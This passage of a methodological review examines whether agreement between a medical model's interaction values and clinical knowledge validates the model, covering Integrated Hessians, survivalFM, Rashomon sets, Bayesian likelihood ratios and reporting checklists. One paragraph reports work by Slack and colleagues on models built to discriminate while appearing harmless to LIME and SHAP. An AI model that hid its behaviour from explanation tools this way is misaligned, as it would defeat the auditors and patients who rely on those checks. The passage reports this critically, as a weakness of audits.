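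In the same study, Torop and colleagues ran a more precise but non-clinical check. They trained two versions of the network, one with filters covering 20 consecutive measurements and one with filters covering 200. Narrow filters make it harder for the network to combine distant parts of the recording. As expected, the interactions in the narrow-filter version were mostly between nearby points, while those in the wide-filter version extended much further. This supports the method's faithfulness, because the expected pattern came from the network's design.

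### Dementia risk in veterans

Shao, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Clinical Data Analysis by Explaining Interaction Effects between Covariates*, use a simpler measure than Integrated Hessians. They take the mixed difference in log-odds between a patient's values and reference values, keep the patient's other features as they are, and divide by the two distances:

$$\frac{f(x_i, x_j) - f(r_i, x_j) - f(x_i, r_j) + f(r_i, r_j)}{(x_i - r_i)(x_j - r_j)}$$

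Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the reference values, which act as a baseline for these two features only. In the toy model of calcium and sex, the score is −0.8 both for a woman with calcium compared with a man without it and for a man with calcium compared with a woman without it, because the division cancels the change of sign. The score therefore equals the product coefficient in a logistic regression, which many clinical researchers already know how to interpret. The score is undefined for patients who have the reference value of either feature.

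Shao and colleagues first tested the score on 50,000 simulated patients with 100 features and 20 true interactions. The scores had the correct sign for all 20 pairs, and their ranking was almost perfect. But the scores for the ten weakest interactions were all close to zero, about the same as for pairs that didn't interact. The network had failed to learn these interactions clearly, so no explanation method could have recovered them. A medical model can fail to learn a known clinical interaction in the same way.

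They then trained a network on the records of 500,000 US veterans aged 65 or over, 88,027 of whom received a diagnosis of dementia within ten years. The network used 29 variables, including age, race, BMI and other illnesses. All the veterans in the data were recorded as Black or white. The two largest scores involving race were:

- **Age and race, +0.69.** Predicted risk rose with age for everyone, but more steeply for Black veterans.
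- **BMI and race, −0.53.** A higher BMI lowered the predicted risk, and it did so more for Black veterans.

Shao and colleagues cite one earlier study for each of the two patterns and conclude that the agreement supports their scores. But the scores and studies agree only in direction, and if the signs were random, both would match a quarter of the time. The researchers list 22 other scores involving race without comparing them to published results, and they say that interactions between dementia risk factors are not well known.

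Another method, which fits a simple regression to the network's predictions, gave 0.41 for age and −0.68 for BMI. The signs are the same, but BMI now has the larger interaction. Shao and colleagues note that retraining a network on the same data would change the scores, but they don't estimate by how much.

The age result could also come from how Shao and colleagues selected patients. They excluded veterans who died within ten years without a dementia diagnosis. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people develop dementia. If 200 of the others die and are excluded, the measured rate is 200 in 800, or 25%. If 400 die, it is 200 in 600, or 33%. So if deaths without dementia increased faster with age among Black veterans, the data would contain a positive interaction between age and race even if dementia followed the same pattern in both groups. The researchers acknowledge that the rule excludes many of the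 oldest patients and plan to repeat the analysis with a shorter follow-up.

### Later uses of Integrated Hessians

Few researchers seem to have used Integrated Hessians on patient data since 2021 and compared the results with known findings. One example is *Effective integration of multi-omics with prior knowledge to identify biomarkers* (Tripathy, Frohock and colleagues, 2025), a study of gene activity and protein levels in brain tissue from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The researchers sorted the genes into 16 groups, each related to a process in the disease, such as lipid metabolism or the immune response. A network summarized each group as a short list of numbers, and a second combined the 16 lists to predict who had the disease. The researchers used Integrated Hessians to measure the interactions between the groups.

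The researchers trained the second network ten times from different random starting weights, a step that was not part of the heart disease experiment. They took the top 10% of interactions from each run and kept those that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. Nine of the remaining interactions involved lipid metabolism, more than involved any other group.

Appearing in at least three of ten training runs is a weak criterion, though. There are 120 possible pairs of groups, so the top 10% contains 12. If each run had picked 12 pairs at random, about eight pairs would still have met the criterion, compared with the 16 that Tripathy and colleagues kept.

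They then looked for support in the literature. Some of the matches are reasonable, such as the one between lipid metabolism and mitochondria, which break down fats for energy. The top-ranked interaction was between lipid metabolism and apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. For this they cite research on ferroptosis, which also involves lipids but, as they say, is a different form of cell death. Researchers who match findings this loosely, and choose them after seeing the results, could probably find some support for most pairs of major brain processes.

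The immune response is missing from Tripathy and colleagues' final list, although they say it is strongly involved in Alzheimer's disease. This mismatch is the more informative result. The immune response's interaction with lipid metabolism ranked 17th, just below the cut-off, and they say they don't know why. The absence may only reflect where they set the cut-off, or the immune response may affect the prediction without interacting much with other processes.

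Integrated Hessians also appears in plant genetics. *Structured multimodal deep learning improves genomic prediction in future environments* uses it to measure interactions between genetic markers and growing conditions in a model of maize yields.

Recent medical studies more often use interactions based on Shapley values. For example, *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators* models sepsis risk in children and plots interactions between blood measurements, including two markers of inflammation. It describes these interactions only as patterns within the fitted model, which is appropriate when there is no outside evidence.

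*Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry* trained its models on people from Greifswald, Germany. The researchers computed interactions for those people and again for participants in other cities where the models still predicted well. This shows whether the models rely on the same interactions for new people. But the models weren't retrained, so similar values in San Diego wouldn't show that the interactions exist in San Diego's data. To find out, the researchers would have to train a new model on that data.

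### Models with interactions that anyone can read

Researchers can avoid attribution methods by using a model whose interactions are explicit. If the toy model were a fitted logistic regression, they could read the −0.8 from its coefficients, with no baseline to choose and no leakage into self terms.

The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 100 features there are 4,950, and estimating a separate coefficient for each requires a great deal of data. Julkunen and Rousu, in *Machine learning for comprehensive interaction modelling improves disease risk prediction*, address this with a model called survivalFM. It extends Cox regression, a standard method for predicting how soon an event such as a diagnosis will occur. The logarithm of a person's risk at any given time is a baseline level plus

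$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \langle p_i, p_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Each feature $i$ has an ordinary weight $\beta_i$ and a short list of numbers $p_i$. To get the interaction weight for two features, the model multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, the lists (0.4, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.6) give 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22. With ten numbers per feature, the interactions among 100 features need 1,000 numbers instead of a separate weight for each of the 4,950 pairs.

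This saving makes the interaction weights depend on each other. If each list had only one number, a positive weight for A and B and a negative weight for A and C would force the weight for B and C to be negative, regardless of the data. Longer lists loosen this restriction, but a weight can still partly reflect other pairs. To check one known interaction, a researcher could also fit an ordinary regression with that product term.

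Julkunen and Rousu tested survivalFM on UK Biobank data. In their model of type 2 diabetes, the largest interaction weight was between blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous few months. The weight was negative, although each measure raised the predicted risk. They attribute this to redundancy, because both measures reflect how well the body controls blood glucose.

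That explanation fits medical knowledge, but the weight could also result from the formula's lack of squared terms. Without them, the formula can't directly represent a risk that levels off at high HbA1c. Glucose and HbA1c are correlated, so their product can stand in for the missing square, as with BMI and waist circumference. Reading the weight doesn't show which explanation is right, but refitting the model with squared terms would help distinguish them.

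Outside evidence can be as indirect here as it is for neural networks. In a model of alcoholic liver disease, survivalFM found a strong interaction between acetate and glutamine, two substances in the blood. Julkunen and Rousu point to their known roles in alcohol metabolism and the build-up of fat in the liver. These roles make it plausible that both substances matter, but they aren't evidence that high levels of both are worse than their separate effects suggest.

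survivalFM generally needed at least 50,000 people in its training data to predict better than Cox regression without interactions. The improvements were also small. In the preprint, the model ranked people by risk significantly better in 26 of 40 comparisons, by an average of 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The published version, *Comprehensive interaction modeling with machine learning improves prediction of disease risk* (2025), covers nine diseases instead of ten and reports better ranking in 30.6% of comparisons. Testing a single interaction chosen in advance takes far fewer people than learning all of them at once, but these results are a reason for caution about interactions learned from the roughly 300 patients in the heart disease data.

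In the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence article *New machine learning method offers better predictions of future disease risk*, Rousu says that users can "directly see why this person was flagged as high risk". This is true of how the model calculates the risk, but medical research still has to explain why the weights have the values they do.

Additive models with pairwise terms are more flexible because they replace each weight with a curve for one feature, and each product with a surface for two features. A researcher can plot these curves and surfaces. *GE-IA-NAM* applies a version of this idea to survival data, using separate functions for individual features and for products of genetic and environmental factors.

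Even these plots need care. In the toy model, we could move the whole effect of calcium, $2c$, from calcium's own curve to the surface for calcium and sex. Every prediction would stay the same, but the surface would rise steeply with calcium and the interaction would look quite different. The mixed difference computed from the surface is −0.8 either way, so comparing that number with the clinical finding is safer than judging the plot by eye.

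A readable model also doesn't show what a different model has learned. If a hospital already uses a neural network, fitting survivalFM to the same records may show that the records contain a known interaction, but the network could have missed it or learned the opposite. Checking the network requires querying it directly or using an attribution method.

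## When does agreement with clinical knowledge validate a model?

Researchers who find that a model's interactions agree with published medicine usually count this in the model's favour. That inference needs three premises:

1. The interaction value correctly reports what the model computes.
2. The clinical finding is true for the same kind of patients, the same outcome and the same scale.
3. A flawed model would probably not have agreed with the finding.

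A model is flawed, as the term is used here, if it relies on relationships that won't hold for the patients it is meant for, even if it predicts well on past records. If all three premises are true, agreement with clinical knowledge makes the model more likely to be sound.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The first premise requires the explanation to be faithful, not just plausible. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* applies Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of plausibility to biomedicine. Under this definition, an explanation is plausible if it convinces people, even if the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

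*Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, gives the example of a classifier that uses patient information in the image background to tell sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights the background is faithful to the classifier but implausible to a doctor, who would look at the tumour. An explanation that highlighted the tumour instead would seem plausible to the doctor but hide the classifier's reliance on the background.

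Comparing interaction values with clinical knowledge tests a model only if the values could have contradicted that knowledge. If researchers try several explanation methods and keep the one whose results look most sensible, some of the agreement comes from their choice. Evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model must come from something other than expert opinion, such as simulated data with known interactions or, for two yes/no features, the model's predictions for all four combinations.

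Some evaluation tools are designed to measure plausibility. With *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, clinicians rate how coherent, relevant and actionable an explanation is, for example on a four-point scale. Those ratings help developers judge whether clinicians can use an explanation, but a high score isn't evidence that the model works the way the explanation suggests. People can also accept explanations too readily. *MiMICRI*, a study of explanations for heart images, cites earlier work by Hohman and colleagues in which participants were quick to rationalize explanations without questioning them.

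A developer could exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but looked harmless when explained with LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods. The trick works because these methods query the model on unrealistic inputs, where it can behave differently. Integrated Hessians also uses unrealistic inputs, so a similar trick may be possible, although Slack and colleagues didn't test it.

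### How much is a match worth?

The premise about flawed models is the easiest to overlook. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{flawed})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often sound models match than flawed ones. Suppose that, before the check, a model is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that 90% of sound models would show the expected interaction. The other 10% miss it because of noise or too little data. The table shows how likely the model is to be sound after the check.

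| Share of flawed models that match | Likelihood ratio of a match | Probability of a sound model after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The middle row is the usual case. If the clinical finding predicts only a sign, about half of all flawed models will get it right by chance, so a match raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to only 64%. A mismatch is more informative because it lowers that probability to 17%. Researchers who emphasize matches and explain away mismatches therefore give more weight to the weaker evidence.

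Errors in the explanation method weaken the evidence further. If the method gave the wrong sign for one model in five, sound models would match only 74% of the time and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.5.

A more specific prediction is a stronger test because fewer flawed models can satisfy it. A flawed model is much less likely to match "negative, between −1.2 and −0.4 log-odds, and stronger in patients over 60" by chance than to match "negative". The leukaemia test was demanding for a similar reason, since the interaction values had to differ between patients who received the same two drugs.

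Janizek and colleagues give an example outside medicine in which a known pattern separated a good model from a bad one. They gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two networks. A large pre-trained network was 98.2% confident that the sentence was positive, and the words "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A smaller network, trained from scratch, was 97.6% confident that it was negative, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "not". Anyone who knows English could have predicted the positive interaction between "not" and "bad", and the network that lacked it got the sentence wrong. This is only one sentence and two networks, but this kind of comparison would justify the premise about flawed models.

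Several matches are stronger evidence than one, but only if each could fail separately. Three independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would raise the probability from 50% to 85%. If one quirk of the data produced all three, they are little more evidence than a single match.

### Choosing the finding after seeing the values

A model with 13 features has 78 pairs of features, and most of those pairs have a large medical literature. A researcher who computes the interactions first and then searches for support will usually find some.

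Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, although they aimed to reduce false discoveries. They trained several kinds of model on data from 442 people with diabetes to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Three of the models indicated an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The researchers then found studies in which high values of both were associated with a higher risk of diabetes.

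Those studies suggest that both measurements matter, which isn't evidence of an interaction. They also concern a different outcome, because everyone in the data already had diabetes. Another model, a transformer, pointed to two different pairs, and the literature search found support for those as well. The support for age and sex was that doctors typically diagnose diabetes in men at a younger age and a lower body mass index. If a search can support whichever interactions a model has, we learn almost nothing about the model when the search succeeds.

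The same team analysed deaths among 14,407 people in a US health survey. They found direct support in the literature for three of the top ten interactions and explained others by "transitive effects", or links through a third factor. For instance, they justified an interaction between blood urea nitrogen and potassium by noting that the first indicates kidney disease and that kidney patients with abnormal potassium die more often, but similar reasoning could connect most pairs of blood tests.

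Their study of fruit fly embryos was better designed because it compared the results with a list that other researchers had already compiled, so nobody could adjust the list to suit the results. The list contained well-established physical interactions between the proteins that switch genes on and off. Three of the top five interactions in the team's basic neural network were on it, while two of the three competing methods had no listed interactions in their top five. The list was incomplete, so an interaction that wasn't on it could still be real.

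Medical researchers can get the same protection by writing down their predictions before they compute any values. Each prediction should specify the two features, the sign, the scale, the outcome, the group of patients and the smallest value that would count as a match. Then they should report every pair on the list. A flawed model that gets each sign right half the time will match five out of ten pairs on average, and a paper that mentions only those five will make the model look perfect. If the paper reports all ten, readers can see that the model did no better than guessing. If the pairs are independent, guessing would produce eight or more matches only about 5% of the time.

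Researchers who test many pairs for statistical significance also need to correct for the number of tests. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) recommends controlling either the chance of any false positive or the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

### Patterns created by medical care

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

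In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. If a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their death rate.

The project's researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they had no way to know what similar patterns the networks contained, so they rejected the networks and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

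Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients would have received the same care. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model with pairwise terms on 9,847 of the project's patients. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive treatment.

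Asthma's effect here is that of a single feature, but care can also create an interaction or reverse one. Here are some invented death rates, in which intensive care halves the risk:

| | Mild pneumonia | Severe pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma, ordinary care | 5% | 20% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 8% | 30% |
| Asthma, intensive care | 4% | 15% |

Under ordinary care, the mixed difference between asthma and severity is 30 − 20 − 8 + 5 = +7 percentage points, so asthma adds more risk in severe cases. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, the records contain only the top and bottom rows, and the mixed difference is 15 − 20 − 4 + 5 = −4. A network that learned these records perfectly would contradict a correct clinical finding about untreated patients, but it would agree with a published study of hospital records, because the same care affected the outcomes in both sets of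 records.

Researchers can look for this by finding out who decided to test or treat each patient, what that person already knew, and what happened between the measurements and the outcome. Whether a pattern is a flaw also depends on the model's use. In slides titled *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes the pneumonia model as correct for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under usual care. The model needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

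Record-keeping can create patterns too. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues discovered this only because the curve for heart rate looked odd.

Such coding would seriously distort an interaction value. The path from a typical baseline patient (0) to a patient with a heart rate of 150 passes through the range between 40 and 120, where the model had no training data. About two-thirds of the Integrated Hessians weight would fall in that range.

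### Equally accurate models with different interactions

Many different models can fit the same records about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. Combining the models into one doesn't necessarily help, because many different combinations may also fit equally well (*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, 2018).

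On the pneumonia data, a model's accuracy reveals little about whether it contains interactions. Caruana and colleagues compared models by the probability that each assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Their model with ten pairwise interactions scored 0.857, and a version with none scored 0.854.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) tests single-feature importance on the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another, though the two models were almost equally accurate. On average, rankings varied by only about 10%. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, attribute such disagreements to limited data, so they are a particular concern for a study with 298 patients.

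Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, studied interactions directly. Their score is the increase in a model's error when they scramble two features together, minus the increases from scrambling each one separately. They applied it to networks that predicted whether 7,214 defendants in Florida would reoffend, and looked for networks whose error was within a fixed tolerance of the original network's.

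They searched for these networks in three ways. For each of the five pairs of features in their main comparison, all three searches found some networks with a positive score and some with a negative one. But the scores were all very close to zero, so these features may barely interact in any of the networks, and the score measures prediction error, which Integrated Hessians does not. Even so, the sign from one network can be an accident of training.

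The range of interaction scores depended heavily on the search method. For age and race, networks trained from different random starting weights had scores between about −0.000008 and +0.000006. When Li and colleagues instead rescaled the original network's inputs as far as the tolerance allowed, the range was −0.0009 to +0.0021, about 200 times as wide. Retraining with new starting weights is the easiest check, and every study of this kind should do it, but it can badly underestimate how much the interactions could vary.

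Searching widely with a generous tolerance lets in poor models. In one example from *CASHomon Sets* (2026), a set of supposedly good decision trees included some that predicted worse than a constant guess. Researchers should therefore test every model in the set on patients it hasn't seen. Those who want to inspect only a few models can use a method that Li, Barnard and Deng propose in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* to pick ones whose attributions differ as much as possible.

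If a hospital's network gives calcium less weight in women, that remains true even if half of all equally good networks do the opposite. But in that case the data didn't force the network to learn this pattern, so a match with clinical knowledge is mostly luck.

Some researchers want to use clinical knowledge to choose among equally good models, which *Position* (2024) lists as one benefit of exploring a Rashomon set. Sarpong and Commey describe a related approach that penalizes a network during training for relying on features that experts consider irrelevant. Both are sensible ways to get a better model, but the model's agreement with that knowledge is then no longer evidence for it, because a flawed model chosen or trained in the same way would agree too. Validation then requires a finding that played no part in choosing or training the model.

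### Small groups and simple models

Estimating an interaction between sex and another risk factor requires comparing four groups of patients, and the smallest group largely determines the estimate's precision. In the Cleveland heart disease records, the standard error of the log-odds interaction between sex and any calcium is about 0.6. If the true interaction were −0.8, about 91% of datasets with this much information would give a negative estimate, compared with 50% if there were no interaction. The likelihood ratio of a negative sign is therefore about 1.8, as in the middle row of the earlier table.

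We could instead require an estimate below −1. Without a true interaction, only about 5% of datasets would produce such an estimate, so the likelihood ratio rises to nearly 8. But 63% of datasets with a true interaction of −0.8 would fail this test. With so few patients, any strict threshold would often reject a sound model.

Researchers can estimate an interval for a network's interaction value by repeatedly resampling the patients with replacement, retraining the network and recomputing the value. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times for the curves in their pneumonia model. They drew wide error bars because the procedure tends to understate the uncertainty of complex models. Predicted risk seemed to fall after the age of 100, but very few patients were that old, and the error bars were wide enough to be consistent with no fall.

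Intervals don't show whether the match depends on the neural network. A researcher can check this by fitting a logistic regression with one product term to the same records. If the regression has the same interaction, the match mainly confirms that the pattern is in the data, and almost any competent model would have shown it, even one with serious flaws elsewhere. For example, asthma lowered the predicted risk in the rules, the logistic regression and the later readable model.

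The comparison still has some value, since it can show that the network missed a pattern the regression found. If only the network has the expected interaction, it may have picked up something too complex for the regression, or it may have fitted noise. Testing both models on new patients would help tell these two possibilities apart.

### Positive and negative controls

Laboratory scientists check a test on samples known to contain a substance and on samples known not to. Interaction values need similar controls, because a value of −0.08 means little until we know what values the method produces when there is no interaction.

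Researchers can create a positive control by planting a pattern in the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for language models in which researchers add a known shortcut, such as a word that gives away the answer, confirm that the model uses it, and then check whether the explanation method ranks it near the top. A medical version could plant an interaction between two features. The pulsar example from the Integrated Hessians paper is a weaker positive control, because nobody had separately confirmed that the network used the pattern.

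Finding a negative control among real clinical features is difficult. If two features both affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one scale, so an expert's opinion that they "don't interact" isn't precise enough. Artificial features avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues use knockoffs, which are fake copies of the features with the same correlations as the originals but no additional information about the outcome. Their method, Diamond, trains a model on the real and fake features together. Any interaction involving a fake feature is false, so these interactions show how high false ones can score.

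A test of Diamond used ten simulated functions, each with 30 features of which only ten mattered, and aimed for at most 20% false discoveries. Diamond did not stay within this limit when it used the raw interaction scores. Pairs of real features had systematically different scores from pairs involving a fake one, even when the real features didn't interact. This is probably because a feature with a strong individual effect changes the network's output a lot, so small irregularities in the network produce larger interaction scores. After a correction for the features' individual effects, Diamond met its target with Integrated Hessians, Expected Hessians and a score based on the network's weights.

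This is direct evidence that a large interaction value between two important features can be a false positive. But Diamond requires training a new network with twice as many inputs, so it doesn't test the model a hospital already uses. Knockoffs also guard only against noise, so they wouldn't filter out the asthma pattern, which is really in the records.

Simulated outcomes provide both kinds of control for a single pair, such as calcium and sex:

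1. Fit a logistic regression without product terms to the real patients.
2. Use its predicted probabilities to draw a new, artificial outcome for every patient.
3. Train the network on these outcomes and compute the interaction value in log-odds.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times.
5. Do the same again after adding the clinically expected interaction to the regression.

The patients, the correlations between their features and the approximate effects of single features stay realistic. The first set of runs shows how often the network matches the clinical finding when the data contain no interaction, and the second shows how often it matches when they contain one. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a likelihood ratio for this network, sample size and explanation method. The ratio accounts for chance and errors in the explanation, but not for biased care or referral, which would need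 separate simulations.

### What to do about a mismatch

A model may contradict a clinical finding for several reasons, and most of them are easier to check than the possibility that the contradiction is a new discovery.

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The explanation is wrong | Compute the mixed difference from the model's own predictions |
| The finding doesn't apply | Compare its patients, outcome and scale with the model's |
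| The data contain an error | Tabulate the raw records and check the codes against the documentation |
| Care or referral created the pattern | Trace how patients entered the data and what treatment they had |
| The model failed to learn the pattern | See whether a simple regression on the same data finds it |
| The finding is new | Repeat the analysis on independent patients |

The first check takes minutes for two yes/no features, and the risk of leakage alone makes it worth doing. If the model's predictions agree with the clinical finding, the interaction value was misleading and the model may be fine.

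A result that matches clinical knowledge needs the same checks as one that conflicts with it, because every reason in the table except a new finding can also produce a match by accident. Janizek and colleagues suspected a problem with the data after seeing the odd result for chest pain, but not after seeing the expected one for calcium and sex, although both came from the same network.

Caruana and colleagues handled an uncertain result more cautiously. In their pneumonia model, the risk of death jumped at age 67 and again at 86. They suggested that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. But they also said the second jump could be an artefact, and proposed training on another sample to see whether it persisted.

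A claim of a new biological finding needs more evidence than a second dataset. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a paper on models of how cells respond to treatments, sets out four requirements for a biological explanation. Changing the proposed cause in an experiment should have the predicted effect. The explanation should also change when the cell's state changes, stay stable when irrelevant features change, and be testable by independent laboratory methods.

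### The argument over explanations in medicine

Some researchers doubt that explanations should count as evidence for a medical model. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough testing on patients from inside and outside the hospital instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) also cautions against requiring explanations for black-box models. It calls what people gain from after-the-fact explanations "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

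In a related argument quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*, the philosopher Alex London says that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, so careful testing of whether an intervention helps patients should come before explaining it. *To explain or not to explain?* cites an experiment suggesting that explanations can also do harm by making wrong predictions harder to recognize.

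Defenders reply that testing can miss errors that an explanation would expose. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) is one of the replies to the critics. The asthma case is the strongest example for the defenders' view. Testing the pneumonia networks at another hospital would probably not have revealed the error, since that hospital would also have treated asthma patients aggressively. A trial that used the predictions to decide whom to admit could have revealed it, but only by putting patients at risk.

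The case is more direct evidence for using readable models than for using Integrated Hessians. The researchers found the asthma pattern in a list of rules, not by explaining a neural network, and inferred that the networks had learned it too. They recognized it as dangerous only because doctors already knew that asthma is a risk. A faithful explanation method could have confirmed the inference, but so could changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in a network's inputs and checking whether the prediction changed.

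The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, says explanations can and should help people audit AI systems and catch their flaws. The full title of *Position* includes the phrase "Explain to Question not to Justify". Certifying a model takes more evidence than finding an error. An explanation can help find an error just by pointing to something suspicious that someone can then verify. Agreement with clinical knowledge can certify a model only if that agreement would be unlikely for an unsound model, and few published comparisons come close to showing this.

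The critics' worries are still current. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, lists problems with explanations, including unstable results, inconsistent methods and limited fidelity to the model. In a September 2026 editorial, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez warn that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

### What reporting guidance covers

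TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, and PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of such studies. Both cover the whole study, including the patients and how the researchers defined the outcome and analysed the data. Readers need these details to judge whether a clinical finding applies to a model's patients and whether medical care could have shaped its labels.

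Sarpong and Commey's checklist concerns the explanation itself. They wrote it for attributions to single features and present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard, but most of its ten items carry over to interaction values:

- **The question:** the model and the exact output, how the study defines and displays its features, and the baseline.
- **The method:** how the method represents a missing feature, the path and number of steps, the axioms it satisfies, and the number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty.
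- **The evidence:** the result of a randomization check, a measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failures that could apply.

Stating the exact output would have shown whether the heart disease network's interaction was measured in probability or log-odds. The item on uncertainty mainly covers errors in computing an attribution. Sarpong and Commey treat uncertainty from training the model as an open problem.

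The checklist has no items about the clinical finding, because it isn't designed for this kind of comparison. A study that wants to use agreement as validation could add the following steps:

1. Before computing any interaction values, list the pairs to test, with a published source and a precise prediction for each.
2. Check that each source matches the model's patients, outcome and scale, and trace how the outcomes in the data arose.
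3. For every pair on the list, compute both the interaction value and the mixed difference.
4. Retrain on resampled patients with new starting weights, and report the interval and the share of networks with the predicted sign.
5. Run the simulated controls, and fit a simple regression for comparison.
6. Report all the pairs, including the mismatches and what the investigation of each one found.
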